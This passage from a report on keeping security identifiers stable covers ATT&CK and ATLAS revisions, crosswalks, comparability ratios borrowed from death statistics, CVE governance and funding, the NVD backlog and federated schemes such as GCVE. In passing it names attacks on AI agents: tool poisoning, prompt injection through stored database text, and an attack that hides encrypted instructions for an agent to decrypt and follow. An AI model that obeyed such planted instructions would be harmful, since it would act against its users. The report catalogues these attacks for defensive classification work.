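Organisations that map security requirements to ATT&CK have a similar tool. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes an editor that flags each mapping whose technique has changed and shows changes to the technique's code, name, description or defences. A person then reviews the flagged mappings one by one.

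### What software can replace by itself

Software can safely replace a revoked code if the old and new definitions match word for word. For example, Impersonation kept its name and text when it moved from T1656 to T1684.001. Under this rule, people will have to review some harmless rewordings, but software will not make replacements such as T1562 to T1685, where the new entry has a different scope.

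Names are a less reliable guide to whether a technique's meaning has changed. In April 2026 MITRE revoked nine techniques in ATT&CK's section on industrial equipment and named a replacement for each. Default Credentials became Insecure Credentials: Default Credentials, which looks like a simple move under a new parent. Spoof Reporting Message became Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message. "Unauthorized" could be broader than "spoofed", which means fake, so someone should compare the definitions before converting old cases.

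MITRE's crosswalk for the April release comes in JSON and CSV, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*. CSV files open in a spreadsheet, so even a bank with no programmers could use the crosswalk.

Elastic advises customers to deal with T1562 and its sub-techniques before the other rules under the old Defense Evasion tactic. That order makes sense because most T1562 codes have a clear replacement, while the remaining rules need someone to decide what the attacker was trying to do. Until customers finish, their coverage chart can understate their coverage, because Elastic leaves off custom rules mapped to a deprecated tactic or technique, even though those rules may still raise alarms. A manager who looked at the chart halfway through the work could see a gap and pay for a product to fill it.

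### Keeping the original label

The bank should add the new code to the record without overwriting the old one. The table shows what the bank could store for an alarm about the Windows firewall.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Original code | T1562.004 |
| Original version | ATT&CK 18.1 |
| Current code | T1686.003 |
| Current version | ATT&CK 20.1 |
| How the code changed | an analyst read the rule and chose the Windows entry |

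MITRE links T1562.004 to T1686, which covers firewalls more generally. The last field records why the bank's code differs from this official replacement. It also separates analysts' decisions from automatic conversions, so if the conversion program has a fault, the bank can redo the automatic ones without repeating the analysts' work.

Other researchers can use the original labels in a published dataset to repeat the study. The original labels also matter for testing a classifier, a program that predicts the codes. If the classifier was trained on version 18.1 labels, scoring it against converted labels would count some correct predictions as errors.

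### Monthly releases in ATLAS

ATLAS now has a new release every month, so a researcher who spends six months labelling AI incidents will see about six versions. If she always uses the latest, her labels from March and August may follow different definitions. For example, the July version of AML.T0110 (AI Agent Tool Poisoning) covers tools that were malicious from the start. She would do better to use one release throughout, keep a list of cases that seem to fit a newer entry, and convert all the labels once at the end.

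A security team can't wait that long to label new attacks. It can use the newest codes for new alarms and convert the codes on old alarms twice a year, as long as each code has its release number beside it.

The release number, such as 2026.07, gives the year and month but doesn't show whether the changes are large or small. The file has a separate format version, which was 6.0.0 in July. Software that reads ATLAS should check both, because a new file layout could break it even if every technique stayed the same.

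Because the July file lacks redirects and reliable modification dates, a user has to compare two release files. A short program can list missing codes, new codes, and changed definitions, but a person would still have to work out which new code, if any, replaced a missing one.

### Links between entries

A crosswalk is more useful if it shows how well each pair of entries matches. The *SKOS Reference*, from the web standards body W3C, defines five relations for this purpose: exactMatch, closeMatch, broadMatch, narrowMatch and relatedMatch. They normally link entries in different catalogs, but they also work between two versions of one catalog.

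| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | people can use either entry for a wide range of purposes | the old AML.T0045 and AML.T0048.004, both about stealing models or data |
| Close | people can use either entry for some searches | the old AML.T0019 and AML.T0115.000, both about publishing poisoned datasets |
| Broad | the second entry is broader | from DLL Side-Loading (T1574.002) to T1574.001, which absorbed it |
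| Narrow | the second entry is narrower | from T1562, impairing defences, to T1686, disabling a firewall |
| Related | the entries are associated, but neither includes the other | the weakness CWE-1427 and the attack AML.T0051, both about prompt injection |

These relations are looser than the five that biologists use to compare groups, because "exact" and "close" depend on what people want to do with the entries as well as which cases they cover. The direction of a broad or narrow link also matters. Records can safely move from T1686 to T1562, because every firewall case is also a case of impaired defences, but they can't safely move the other way.

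The type of link between two entries determines what software may do with them. Mapping Commons' *How to pick the right mapping predicates* gives the example of a program that may merge two entries if the link is exact but not if it is close. A hospital searching for past reports of poisoned data could follow both kinds of link, since a few irrelevant results do little harm. It should follow only exact links when counting cases.

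Software may also chain exact links, so if A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, then A exactly matches C. W3C doesn't allow this for close links, in order to avoid "compound errors". For example, suppose each catalog in a series has a category with 100 cases, and each category shares 80 cases with the next. The first and third categories share at least 60 cases, and the first and fourth at least 40. After five links, the first and last may have none in common, even though each category shares 80 cases with the next.

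Both entries should be kept even when a link marks them as exact matches. W3C warns against using a stronger web standard that declares two things identical, because software would then merge their names and other properties. Two attack entries with nearly the same meaning would end up with two official names, and later changes to one catalog would be hard to separate from the other catalog's content.

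Golpayegani and colleagues describe a formal model that uses SKOS to match ethical AI principles from different documents. MITRE does not use SKOS for the links from ATLAS to ATT&CK. Each link in the ATLAS file contains only an ATT&CK code and a web address, so the reader has to guess how closely the two entries match.

Treating those links as exact would cause mistakes. MITRE links the ATLAS entry Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000) and its sub-techniques for preprint repositories and technical blogs to T1596. A program that chained the links would treat a preprint repository and a blog as the same thing. It would also equate the two parent entries, which have the same name but differ in scope. The ATLAS entry covers research papers and documentation, while T1596 mainly covers records such as domain registrations, security certificates and network scans.

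### A probable error in ATLAS

In release 2026.07, MITRE links both AML.T0106 and AML.T0107 to ATT&CK's T1211. AML.T0106, Exploitation for Credential Access, covers attackers who use a software flaw to collect passwords and other credentials. AML.T0107, Exploitation for Defense Evasion, covers attackers who use a flaw to get past security features. T1211 had the same name as AML.T0107 until April 2026, so that link was right when MITRE made it. The link from AML.T0106 is almost certainly wrong, because ATT&CK has a separate technique named Exploitation for Credential Access (T1212).

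MITRE created both ATLAS entries on 30 January 2026, so someone may have copied the link from one to the other or mistyped the last digit. Comparing the names of the linked entries would reveal the mistake, but comparing the code with the web address would not, since both contain T1211.

The error could affect anyone who uses the links to convert AI incidents into ATT&CK codes. A company that recorded ten credential thefts under AML.T0106 would end up with ten cases of Exploitation for Stealth, the current name of T1211. If its software also treated the links as exact matches and chained them, it would merge stealing credentials and evading defences into one technique.

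The link from AML.T0107 also needs correcting, because that technique's definition includes disabling security software, which ATT&CK moved to T1687 in the April split. MITRE could correct both entries by linking AML.T0106 to T1212, and AML.T0107 to both T1211 and T1687 as narrower matches.

### Counts that change when attacks do not

Even a careful conversion can change the number of cases in a category. Suppose a hospital group filed 120 incidents from 2025 under an old code. Its staff classify the same incidents again under the new version and put only 90 of them under the successor. Classifying the same records under both versions is called double coding, and dividing the new count by the old one gives the comparability ratio:

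ratio = cases under the new version ÷ cases under the old version = 90 ÷ 120 = 0.75

If exactly the same attacks happened again in 2026, the hospital's chart would show a 25% fall. To compare the years fairly, the staff can multiply the old count of 120 by the ratio of 0.75, which gives 90. If they then record 99 cases under the new version in 2026, the raw count falls 17.5%, from 120 to 99, even though attacks became 10% more common, rising from an adjusted 90 to 99.

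### Double coding 1.85 million deaths

Public health agencies have used this method for decades. The United States began using the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) for deaths in 1999. It has about 8,000 categories, compared with about 5,000 in the ninth revision (ICD-9). In *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) measured the effect on death statistics by reclassifying deaths from 1996 that already had ICD-9 codes. They included 1,852,671 of the year's 2,314,690 deaths, or 80%. Software coded most of the records but rejected about a fifth, and staff had time to code only 13,703 of those by hand.

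| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | coders more often choose the illness that led to the pneumonia |
| Viral hepatitis | 0.8343 | coders choose HIV if the certificate lists both |
| Cancer | 1.0068 | deaths moved in and out in similar numbers |
| Septicemia (blood infection) | 1.1949 | coders choose it over pneumonia, and it now includes septic shock |
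| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | it now includes diagnoses such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" |

Pneumonia is the most useful case for attack catalogs. Its ICD-9 codes correspond neatly to a block of ICD-10 codes, so a crosswalk would have shown no problem. Deaths attributed to pneumonia still fell by about 30%, because the new rules changed how coders choose between conditions listed on the same certificate. The same could happen if a security team kept its ATLAS codes but began recording only the main technique in each incident. A double-coding study therefore has to repeat the whole coding process from the original reports, including any rules for choosing between codes.

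A ratio can also be near 1 when many records have moved. The ratio for cancer was close to 1, although cancer gained many deaths that ICD-9 had put under pneumonia and lost others, for example to HIV. The ratio for suicide was also close to 1, but very few deaths moved. An analyst should therefore publish how many records entered and left each category, as well as the ratio. If 30 of 100 incidents leave a code and 30 others enter it, the ratio is 1.00, but 30 of the 100 incidents now under that code are different.

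### When a ratio stops being valid

A ratio depends on the mix of cases in the year studied. ICD-9 had a category, presenile dementia, for many deaths that ICD-10 counts as Alzheimer's disease. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths in that category rose from 11,877 to 15,672, while those under Alzheimer's disease rose only from 21,397 to 22,725. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the Alzheimer's ratio would have been at least 1.69 with 1998 deaths, and perhaps 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. Attacks on AI can change much faster than causes of death, so a ratio from 2024 incidents may be a poor guide to 2026, and the safest records to double code are those from just before the change.

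Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* multiplies the state's 317 septicemia deaths in 1998 by 1.19, which gives about 377 to compare with the 1999 count. But CDC's *Health, United States* warns that national ratios may not suit figures for a single age group, race or sex, because the causes of death differ between groups. Similarly, a ratio calculated from banks' records might mislead a hospital, since its AI systems face different attacks.

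Recoding mistakes can also produce a false ratio. Anderson and colleagues found a ratio of 0.9144 for bacterial infections of the blood in newborns, mainly because of errors in the ICD-10 software. They expected the ratio to rise once programmers corrected the errors. Without a manual check, an analyst might have attributed the effect of a software fault to the new classification.

The two counts must also cover the same categories before one is divided by the other. Miniño and Anderson, in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability*, note that an older summary list counted accidents together with the harmful effects of medical treatment, while the newer list separates them. The ratio of the new total to the old would reflect the change in the lists as well as the change in the codes. ATT&CK users could make the same mistake by counting a technique with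 its sub-techniques in one version and without them in the next.

Miniño and Anderson released a fuller file with both sets of codes for nearly all of 2,318,212 records, so researchers can calculate ratios for groups they choose. Only 21,290 records, or 0.9%, have no ICD-10 codes. In some cases the agency had lost the input files it needed for recoding, and in others it had corrected the cause of death without updating those files. It kept the incomplete records and flagged them so that users could check whether they differed from the rest. A company that saves only the code for each AI incident, and not the report behind it, will lack the information it needs to recode any of its records.

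### Estimating a split from a sample

Few organisations can reclassify every old record, but they can estimate how the records divide by rereading a random sample. Suppose MITRE splits an entry under which a company has filed 3,000 incidents, and staff reread 60 of them. If 42 of the 60, or 70%, belong in one of the two new entries, the standard error of that share is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 60, or about 0.059. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 12 percentage points. The company can therefore estimate that 2,100 of its old incidents belong in that entry, with a 95% interval of about 1,750 to 2,450.

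Halving the margin takes four times as many records. With 240 incidents and the same 70%, the interval would be about 64% to 76%. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on the decision. A sample of 60 is enough to show that the first half is larger, but not to detect a 5% rise in attacks the following year.

The sample has to be random. If staff choose the incidents with the longest reports because these are easier to classify, they will probably over-represent serious attacks. They should also count the reports that have too little detail to classify, and not force them into either half. Having two people classify the same sample separately would show whether the new definitions are clear enough to use. Disagreement on 15 of the 60 incidents would be a larger problem than the margin of error.

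The estimate applies only to totals. If the company used it to relabel its 3,000 incidents at random, 70% one way and 30% the other, the totals would look right but about 42% of the individual labels would be wrong. A classifier trained on those labels would learn little about how the two new codes differ. Until someone reads an incident, its record should keep the old code and version, with both new codes listed as candidates.

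## Central registries

Users have to convert many records themselves partly because each catalog's editors decide alone how to number entries and what to publish about a change. A registry issues identifiers, or authorises others to issue them, and keeps the authoritative list. It can do some of this conversion once for everyone. The best-known registry in computer security is the CVE programme. Many people treated it as permanent until April 2025, when its operator warned that it might have to stop.

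### How CVE assigns a number

A CNA reserves an identifier from the programme's central system. When it is ready to disclose the flaw, it completes a record in a standard format, with a description and the affected products, and publishes it to the central list. Databases and security products worldwide then copy the record.

Above the CNAs, Roots settle disputes, MITRE runs the computer systems, and CISA funds the program. The CVE Board has 21 full members and three liaisons, according to runZero (2026), a security company whose head of research, Tod Beardsley, sits on the Board. CISA holds three of the 24 seats. The Board mostly gives advice, and MITRE makes the final decisions, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026).

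Because all CVE numbers come from one pool, two CNAs can't give the same number to different flaws. One flaw can still get more than one number, as the libwebp flaw did in 2023, but a single list makes duplicates easier to repair. Once Google had rejected CVE-2023-5129, anyone who looked up the number could find the rejection, whichever advisory had led them there.

A single programme can also change the rules for everyone. In 2013 the Board chose a longer number format, and every CNA followed it. With five separate registries for software flaws, five boards would have had to agree. CNAs also have a reason to follow the rules, because they need the programme's permission to assign numbers.

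The CVE list is incomplete on purpose. In August 2026 CISA told federal agencies that CVE is "not a comprehensive list of cybersecurity vulnerabilities", as *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports. CISA said the list leaves out flaws in one organisation's own web application and unsafe settings in login systems, and that such exclusions keep the numbering usable. Many AI flaws will fall into these two categories. If a bank lets its own chatbot read every customer's file, no one outside the bank needs to install a fix, so a shared number would help few people. The bank can still file the case under a class identifier, such as LLM03:2026 for excessive agency.

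### The contract scare of April 2025

In a letter made public on 15 April 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the CVE Board that MITRE's contract was about to expire. The contract also covered CWE, so the numbers for types of weakness were at risk too. MITRE officials said that after a lapse they would publish no new CVE records and the website would eventually go offline, according to CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*. Old records would have stayed on GitHub.

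CISA extended the contract one day before it was due to end, using an option that ran to March 2026. The whole contract, not just the extension, was worth $57.8 million.

In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity denied that money had been the problem. He blamed "a contract administration issue" and said that CISA had resolved it before the contract lapsed. Even if that is true, it doesn't make the programme any safer, since MITRE can't keep working without a contract, funded or not. Funding does not seem to have been secure either. Pete Allor, a CVE Board member, told CSO Online that CVE used to compete with other projects for whatever was left in CISA's budget.

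If the contract for the CVE list had lapsed, existing identifiers would have kept working, because many organisations hold copies of the list. It is less clear who could have added new ones. If two groups had each continued the series, both might have issued CVE-2025-60001, one for a flaw in a browser and the other for a flaw in a chatbot, and the number would no longer have identified a single flaw. The security company VulnCheck prepared for a breakdown by reserving blocks of numbers in advance, which is safe because the central system had already set those numbers aside.

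During the scare, a group of Board members announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit meant to give the programme a neutral home. They argued that a resource used worldwide should not depend on one government.

CISA replied in September 2025 with a plan to move CVE from a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era". By then the programme had more than 460 CNAs, up from 412 the previous October. CISA promised better representation for other countries, researchers and open-source developers, and said it was looking at ways to diversify funding.

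CISA did not offer to give up its role. In *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, Andersen argues that private bodies face conflicts of interest because they put shareholder value above national security. This is a good reason not to sell CVE to a security company, but a weaker objection to the CVE Foundation, which has no shareholders. Software suppliers could still put pressure on a foundation that depended on their donations to number some flaws and not others.

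### A new contract and a stalled amendment

By early 2026 CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. CVE Board members learned in January that there would be "no funding cliff in March". CSO Online's sources say that CVE now has a protected line in CISA's budget, which would be an improvement. This is hard to confirm because the contract's terms are secret even from the Board. One member asked to see it at several meetings, and MITRE refused, citing legal protections. Outsiders can't tell how much the programme costs, how long the contract lasts or what could end it. Allor suggested that the CVE Foundation might now do better to work with the existing arrangement than to fight it.

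Representatives Ramirez and Whitesides proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have made CISA formally responsible for CVE and cut the Board to at most 15 members. The director of CISA would have appointed the rotating members but could have removed them only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. Money for CVE would have stayed available until CISA spent it, and other countries could have contributed.

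Beardsley liked parts of the plan because he wants a Board that can make MITRE act, for example by demanding better descriptions. But he worried that foreign governments might build their own systems if CVE became an explicit arm of the US government. On 30 June the House rejected the terms for debating the bill, so members did not reach the amendment. In August officials warned that writing rigid rules into law could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

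CISA published a longer version of its quality plan on 23 September 2026. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) collected reactions from people who use the data. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck pointed out that the programme could already measure much of what the plan proposes to track, but does not publish the results. Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP group on product identifiers, said the plan would not fix the most important problem, the growing share of new records with no product identifier that software can read. A month later, CISA's vulnerability response chief, Lindsey Cerkovnik, announced her departure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

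### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

The number of CVE records grew steadily for years and then jumped. The totals below are rounded to the nearest thousand.

| Year | New CVE records |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,000 |
| 2021 | 20,000 |
| 2022 | 25,000 |
| 2023 | 29,000 |
| 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2025 | 48,000 |
| 2026, to mid-November | more than 100,000 |

The 2026 CVE count passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). In mid-September, when the count was about 67,000, forecasters expected 96,000 for the whole year (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). CNAs therefore published about 33,000 records in the next two months, or more than 16,000 a month.

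Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover flaws. The group counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Attackers exploited 141 distinct flaws from January through August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so known exploitation grew much more slowly than disclosure.

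CVE coped with the extra numbers because hundreds of CNAs assign them, but the work that stayed with one central team did not keep up. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, copies every CVE record and used to add a severity score, a list of affected products and a CWE code for the type of weakness, a step NIST calls enrichment. In 2025 its staff enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. At a conference in April 2026, the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth said that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

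On 15 April, NIST (2026) announced that it would enrich only records that meet certain criteria, with priority for flaws that attackers are known to have used and flaws in critical software. It lists the rest as "Lowest Priority" and may enrich them if someone asks by email. It also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 to "Not Scheduled". If NIST enriched 42,000 records again this year, it would cover fewer than half of those that CNAs have already published.

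NIST attributes the change to a 263% increase in CVE submissions between 2020 and 2025. The 2025 total was about 2.6 times the 2020 total, an increase of about 160%, so NIST seems to have confused the ratio with the increase. Submissions have grown faster in 2026 than in any of those years.

### What the cut means for AI software

An AI library can be widely used without counting as critical software. NIST's 2021 definition covers software with special privileges or control over access to data. The categories NIST listed at the time include operating systems, web browsers and security tools, but not AI frameworks. An agent that holds passwords and runs commands could fit the general definition, but NIST would have to decide that it does.

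Suppose a small team maintains a free library that connects chatbots to company databases, and a researcher finds that text stored in a database can take over the chatbot. The CNA publishes a short CVE record without a CWE code. In 2023, NIST would eventually have added one, perhaps CWE-74, the general code for injection. Now the record may stay without a code. Anyone who reads the description will still understand the flaw, but a search for prompt injection under CWE-1427 or the broader entries above it will miss the record.

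Researchers who use NVD weakness codes to track trends in AI flaws will probably find too few from early 2024, when the backlog began, and the shortfall may continue after April 2026 for software outside NIST's priorities. Their counts could fall even if attacks are increasing. CNAs can add CWE codes themselves, and CISA has a separate enrichment project, Vulnrichment, so researchers should check those sources before concluding that a record has no code.

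NIST has also stopped reanalysing every record that a CNA changes after enrichment, and now does so only if it knows that the change affects its own additions. The most useful repair in the libwebp case was a change of this kind, in which Google extended a record about Chrome to name the library. NIST would very likely notice a change in such a well-known case, but a small supplier who makes the same correction may have to email NIST, or people who rely on the NVD will keep seeing the old list of products.

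In August, NIST asked for ideas on modernising the NVD (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). The comment period closed on 13 October.

### The proposal for a Global Vulnerability Catalog

The backlog is in the NVD, while the contract scare concerned the CVE programme itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes to separate the two programmes' jobs more firmly. A Global Vulnerability Catalog would replace the CVE programme, issue identifiers and keep the basic records. National or regional programmes would add severity scores, warnings and other services for their own users, so the identifiers would continue if one country cut its services.

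Several governments, industry and charities would pay for the catalog, and its governing body would include other countries and people who use the records. The institute wants to keep all existing CVE identifiers and data, so no one would have to convert old records. It also wants the database to reject records that don't follow the required format. If the format required a product identifier, this would help with Alrich's complaint, but it could also delay a record when the CNA doesn't yet know which products have the flaw.

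The institute asks the White House to open talks with other governments, and Congress to commit to a successor and hold hearings. It also asks CISA to publish basic facts about the programme, including its yearly budget and who owns its intellectual property. Ownership matters for stable identifiers because millions of stored codes begin with CVE, which MITRE has registered as a trademark. If a successor could keep the records but not the name, it would have to change the prefix on new identifiers, and software would have to recognise both the old and new prefixes.

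Several funders would make a sudden shutdown less likely, but governments could still disagree about which flaws to publish or fall behind with payments. The strongest part of the proposal is its narrow remit. Issuing a number costs little compared with analysing a flaw, so a body that only issued numbers would be easier to fund when budgets are tight.

### Registries in biology

Biologists also use central registries, and they give them very different amounts of power.

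Bacteriologists once had tens of thousands of published names, many for organisms that nobody could identify any more. On 1 January 1980 they published the Approved Lists of Bacterial Names, which kept about 2,500 names, and all others lost their standing. Since then, a new name has counted only after it appears in one particular journal, either in an article or in the journal's list of names published elsewhere. A microbiologist can therefore check a name in a single series of publications instead of searching two centuries of literature.

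The reset created an ambiguity that editors of attack catalogs should avoid. Because the rules let bacteriologists give a dropped name to a different organism, a name in a 1950 paper may not refer to the bacterium that has that name today, and readers need the paper's date to notice. Bacteriologists accepted this because few people still used the dropped names. But attack codes are still in thousands of detection rules, and software won't check the date unless someone has programmed it to.

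Mycologists chose to control only new names of fungi. Since 1 January 2013, an author who names a fungus has had to register the name with a recognised database, such as MycoBank or Index Fungorum, and print the number it issues. A name without a number is not validly published, so the rule needs no inspectors. The database staff don't judge whether the fungus is a new species, which keeps registration quick and leaves scientific disputes to scientists.

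Virologists went furthest in centralising, because the International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses (ICTV) decides the official classification as well as the names. Specialist groups and other researchers propose changes, the executive committee reviews them, and the members vote. The ICTV then publishes a numbered list of every recognised species. Virologists can still disagree about where a species ends, but each release has only one official answer. If a paper gives the release number, it avoids the problem with the invented beetle name *Aus niger*, which four authors used to mean different things.

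The committee's power to classify viruses also lets it rename species on a large scale. In 2021 it decided that every virus species needed a two-part name, and the species that includes the virus behind COVID-19 is now *Betacoronavirus pandemicum*. The change barely affected doctors because they use the name of the virus itself, SARS-CoV-2, which stayed the same. Identifiers for classes of attack are similarly separate from identifiers for individual attacks.

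ATLAS works most like the International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses (ICTV), since one body decides which classes exist and publishes them in numbered releases. But the ICTV's website also shows the history of each group across releases, so a reader can trace an old species name to the present one. A reader can't do the same for the code AML.T0019 in the ATLAS release file.

### MITRE's control of ATT&CK and ATLAS

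MITRE runs CVE under contract to CISA and also edits CWE, ATT&CK and ATLAS. Outsiders can submit techniques and reports for ATT&CK and ATLAS, but MITRE decides what to publish. No CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) or equivalent body can issue an ATLAS code.

In February 2026, MITRE announced a 12-member ATT&CK Advisory Council (MITRE, 2026). Two members work for MITRE and six for companies that sell security products or services, including Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike. The others come from JPMorgan Chase, the hospital company HCA Healthcare, CISA and Purdue University. The council advises on strategy, methods, quality standards and openness, and MITRE says it has no governing authority.

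The council could still press MITRE to stop reusing a code for a narrower entry. Some of its members come from organisations that had to convert their rules after the April split of Defense Evasion. MITRE can refuse, though, and members from security vendors may care more about current rules than about old research data. The announcement covers only ATT&CK, so it gives ATLAS users no comparable group.

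MITRE edits several catalogs but has not always kept them consistent. Its own sites have listed different sets of ATLAS codes, and ATLAS kept a link to an ATT&CK tactic after MITRE had redefined it. Catalogs with a common owner still need a shared procedure for updating links. Common ownership also concentrates risk, because trouble at one organisation could affect the codes for flaws, weaknesses and attacks together.

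### What a registry for AI entries would need

No organisation can do for classes of AI attack what the CVE programme does for software flaws. MITRE, NIST, OWASP and Cisco each issue codes under their own names, and none can stop another from issuing its own code for the same attack. A central registry would first need to give people a reason to use its codes. Mycologists register new fungal names because the names aren't valid otherwise. The nearest equivalent for attacks would be for large buyers, security products or journals to accept only registered codes, but they have little reason to do that until the registry is better than the catalogs they already use.

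A central registry would also need a rule for what counts as one class. CVE's main test is whether developers can fix two flaws independently, which doesn't help decide whether poisoned datasets and poisoned models are one kind of attack or two. The registry could follow the ICTV and settle these questions by vote, or give each class a reference case and let users draw some of the boundaries themselves. A vote produces a single answer in each release but makes every reclassification a decision for the whole field.

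Delegating the assignment of identifiers is harder for classes of attack than for individual flaws. A software company knows its own products, so CVE can give it a clear scope. An attack such as indirect prompt injection affects many companies' products, so no one company is the obvious choice to define it. The registry might instead delegate by subject, with one group for attacks on training data, another for attacks on agents, and a single body above them to decide cases that fall between the two.

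A central registry would also need a route for appeals. In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI published an attack that hides instructions in encrypted text, which filters can't read, and gets an AI agent to decrypt and follow them. Adversa had reported it to xAI eleven weeks earlier and received an acknowledgement but no date for a fix, according to *Policy Pulse*. The CVE rules let a Root step in when a supplier doesn't answer a report about a flaw in its product. But an analyst who thinks the attack method deserves a separate ATLAS code can only suggest one to MITRE.

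New reporting schemes will make a shared source of identifiers more useful. A draft of the 2027 defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee has a section on a Defense Department programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If that programme issues its own identifiers, a failure that also appears in AVID and the AI Incident Database could have three, which someone will have to match.

A registry that many people depend on would also need a shutdown plan covering where the complete list is stored, who may continue issuing identifiers, and how much notice the funder must give. The CVE programme had public copies of its data in April 2025, but when its operator warned of a shutdown, users had about a day to find out who would issue new identifiers.

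## Federated schemes and how they compare

If a single registry issues all identifiers, its failure can affect everyone. If several bodies issue them independently, the others can continue when one stops, but two of them might give the same code to different attacks. A federated scheme prevents this by giving each issuer its own prefix. If a bank has the prefix X-7 and a university has X-8, the bank can publish X-7-1 and the university X-8-1 at the same time without consulting each other.

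Someone still has to maintain the list of prefixes, but it changes only when an issuer joins or leaves. Two issuers can still give the same attack different codes, so users have to work out which codes match.

### How GCVE numbers flaws

The Global CVE Allocation System (GCVE) works this way for software flaws. *GCVE* (Dulaunoy, 2026) dates the system's launch to 16 April 2025, the day after the warning about CVE's contract became public. Dulaunoy heads CIRCL, the Luxembourg response centre that runs GCVE. CyberScoop reports that CVE's funding scare prompted work on competing models.

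GCVE Numbering Authorities (GNAs) issue GCVE identifiers. Each GNA has a number, which appears in every identifier it issues. The recommended format then adds a year and a number that the GNA hasn't used before.

| Code | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| GCVE-0-2023-40224 | the same flaw as CVE-2023-40224 |
| GCVE-1-2025-0018 | a CIRCL record that CIRCL links to CVE-2025-65095 as equal |
| GCVE-100-305076 | entry VDB-305076 in VulDB, a commercial vulnerability database |
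| GCVE-65535-Ivanti/Avalanche-1 | a test code that shows how free the format is |

GCVE reserves the issuer number 0 for existing CVE identifiers, so every CVE number already has a GCVE form. Software that compares codes as text has to convert one form to the other, or it will count the same flaw twice. VulDB's *Global CVE Allocation System* describes how the company similarly added its GCVE prefix to its existing numbers, so nobody had to look up new ones.

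GCVE's *Recommendations and Best Practices for ID Allocation* (2026) requires only the prefix and lets issuers put almost anything after it, up to a total of 255 characters. The test code in the table contains a company and a product name, and either could change. GCVE asks issuers to keep codes readable, but doesn't warn them against including facts that may go out of date.

GCVE publishes a directory of issuers and where to find their records. CIRCL's software checks a digital signature on the directory, because an attacker who altered it could send users to false records. Users choose which issuers to trust. Issuers can be CVE Numbering Authorities, incident response teams, suppliers that regularly disclose flaws in their own products, or other organisations with a public disclosure policy and a suitable source of records.

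### The rules for GCVE's issuers

GCVE sets out its shared methods in documents called Best Current Practices. At the end of October 2026, GCVE's *Best Current Practice (BCP)* listed eleven, five of them drafts, and described compliance as strongly recommended but not mandatory. The list skips BCP-08 without explanation, the kind of gap that makes ATLAS codes hard to interpret.

One of the drafts, GCVE (2026), covers stability by forbidding issuers to reuse a withdrawn code or to change an existing code so that it refers to a "completely different vulnerability". This wording would not have stopped MITRE from keeping TA0005 when it narrowed Defense Evasion to Stealth, because the two tactics overlap heavily. The draft is stricter about gaps in the numbering, since even an issuer that shares its records only with a private group must publish which codes it has issued, reserved or rejected.

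The record format is more advanced than anything in the AI catalogs. GCVE (2026) defines twelve record types, including a "deprecation" record for a withdrawn or merged entry. A deprecation record must link to at least one other record, so it can serve as a tombstone. But software that can't read a record's type must treat it as an ordinary advisory, so a damaged deprecation record could look like a report of a new flaw.

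The format has nine suggested types of link. "Equal", "superset", "subset" and "overlap" match four of the five relations that biologists use to compare groups. The fifth is "disjoint", and the format's "not equal" is broader, since two overlapping flaws are also not equal. "Opposes" means that an issuer disputes another's record. Under CVE, a supervising organisation can rule on the dispute, whereas GCVE has no body to do this and publishes both views.

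In July 2026, GCVE also created GNA 65530, a namespace for community-proposed updates to CVE records that the original publisher can't or won't make quickly. GCVE (2026) says that each code should follow the number of the CVE record it concerns. If this namespace had existed in 2023, someone could have used it to publish the library name missing from Google's Chrome record for the libwebp flaw.

These corrections don't alter the CVE record, so they help only people whose software reads both. The draft rules, BCP-11, were not yet among the listed documents in October. They will need a way to distinguish two conflicting corrections to the same CVE record, because both would follow the same number.

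### The EU database and GitHub's advisories

The European Union Vulnerability Database (EUVD), run by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, gives vulnerabilities its own identifiers and lists the CVE number where there is one. It is also GNA 2 in GCVE. GCVE lists a web address for the EUVD but no data feeds like those it lists for CIRCL, so a program can't collect the EU records in the same way.

ENISA also works inside the CVE programme, where it became a Root in November 2025 and so recruits and supervises CNAs in Europe. Organisations now often issue identifiers in both CVE and GCVE. CIRCL runs GCVE but became a CNA in May (CIRCL, 2026), and Dulaunoy welcomed a faster path to "globally recognised vulnerability identifiers". Passbolt, a password manager company, became GNA 121 in June and announced on 3 December that it was also a CNA. It can now issue two identifiers for one flaw, and users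 will not know that they match unless Passbolt links them.

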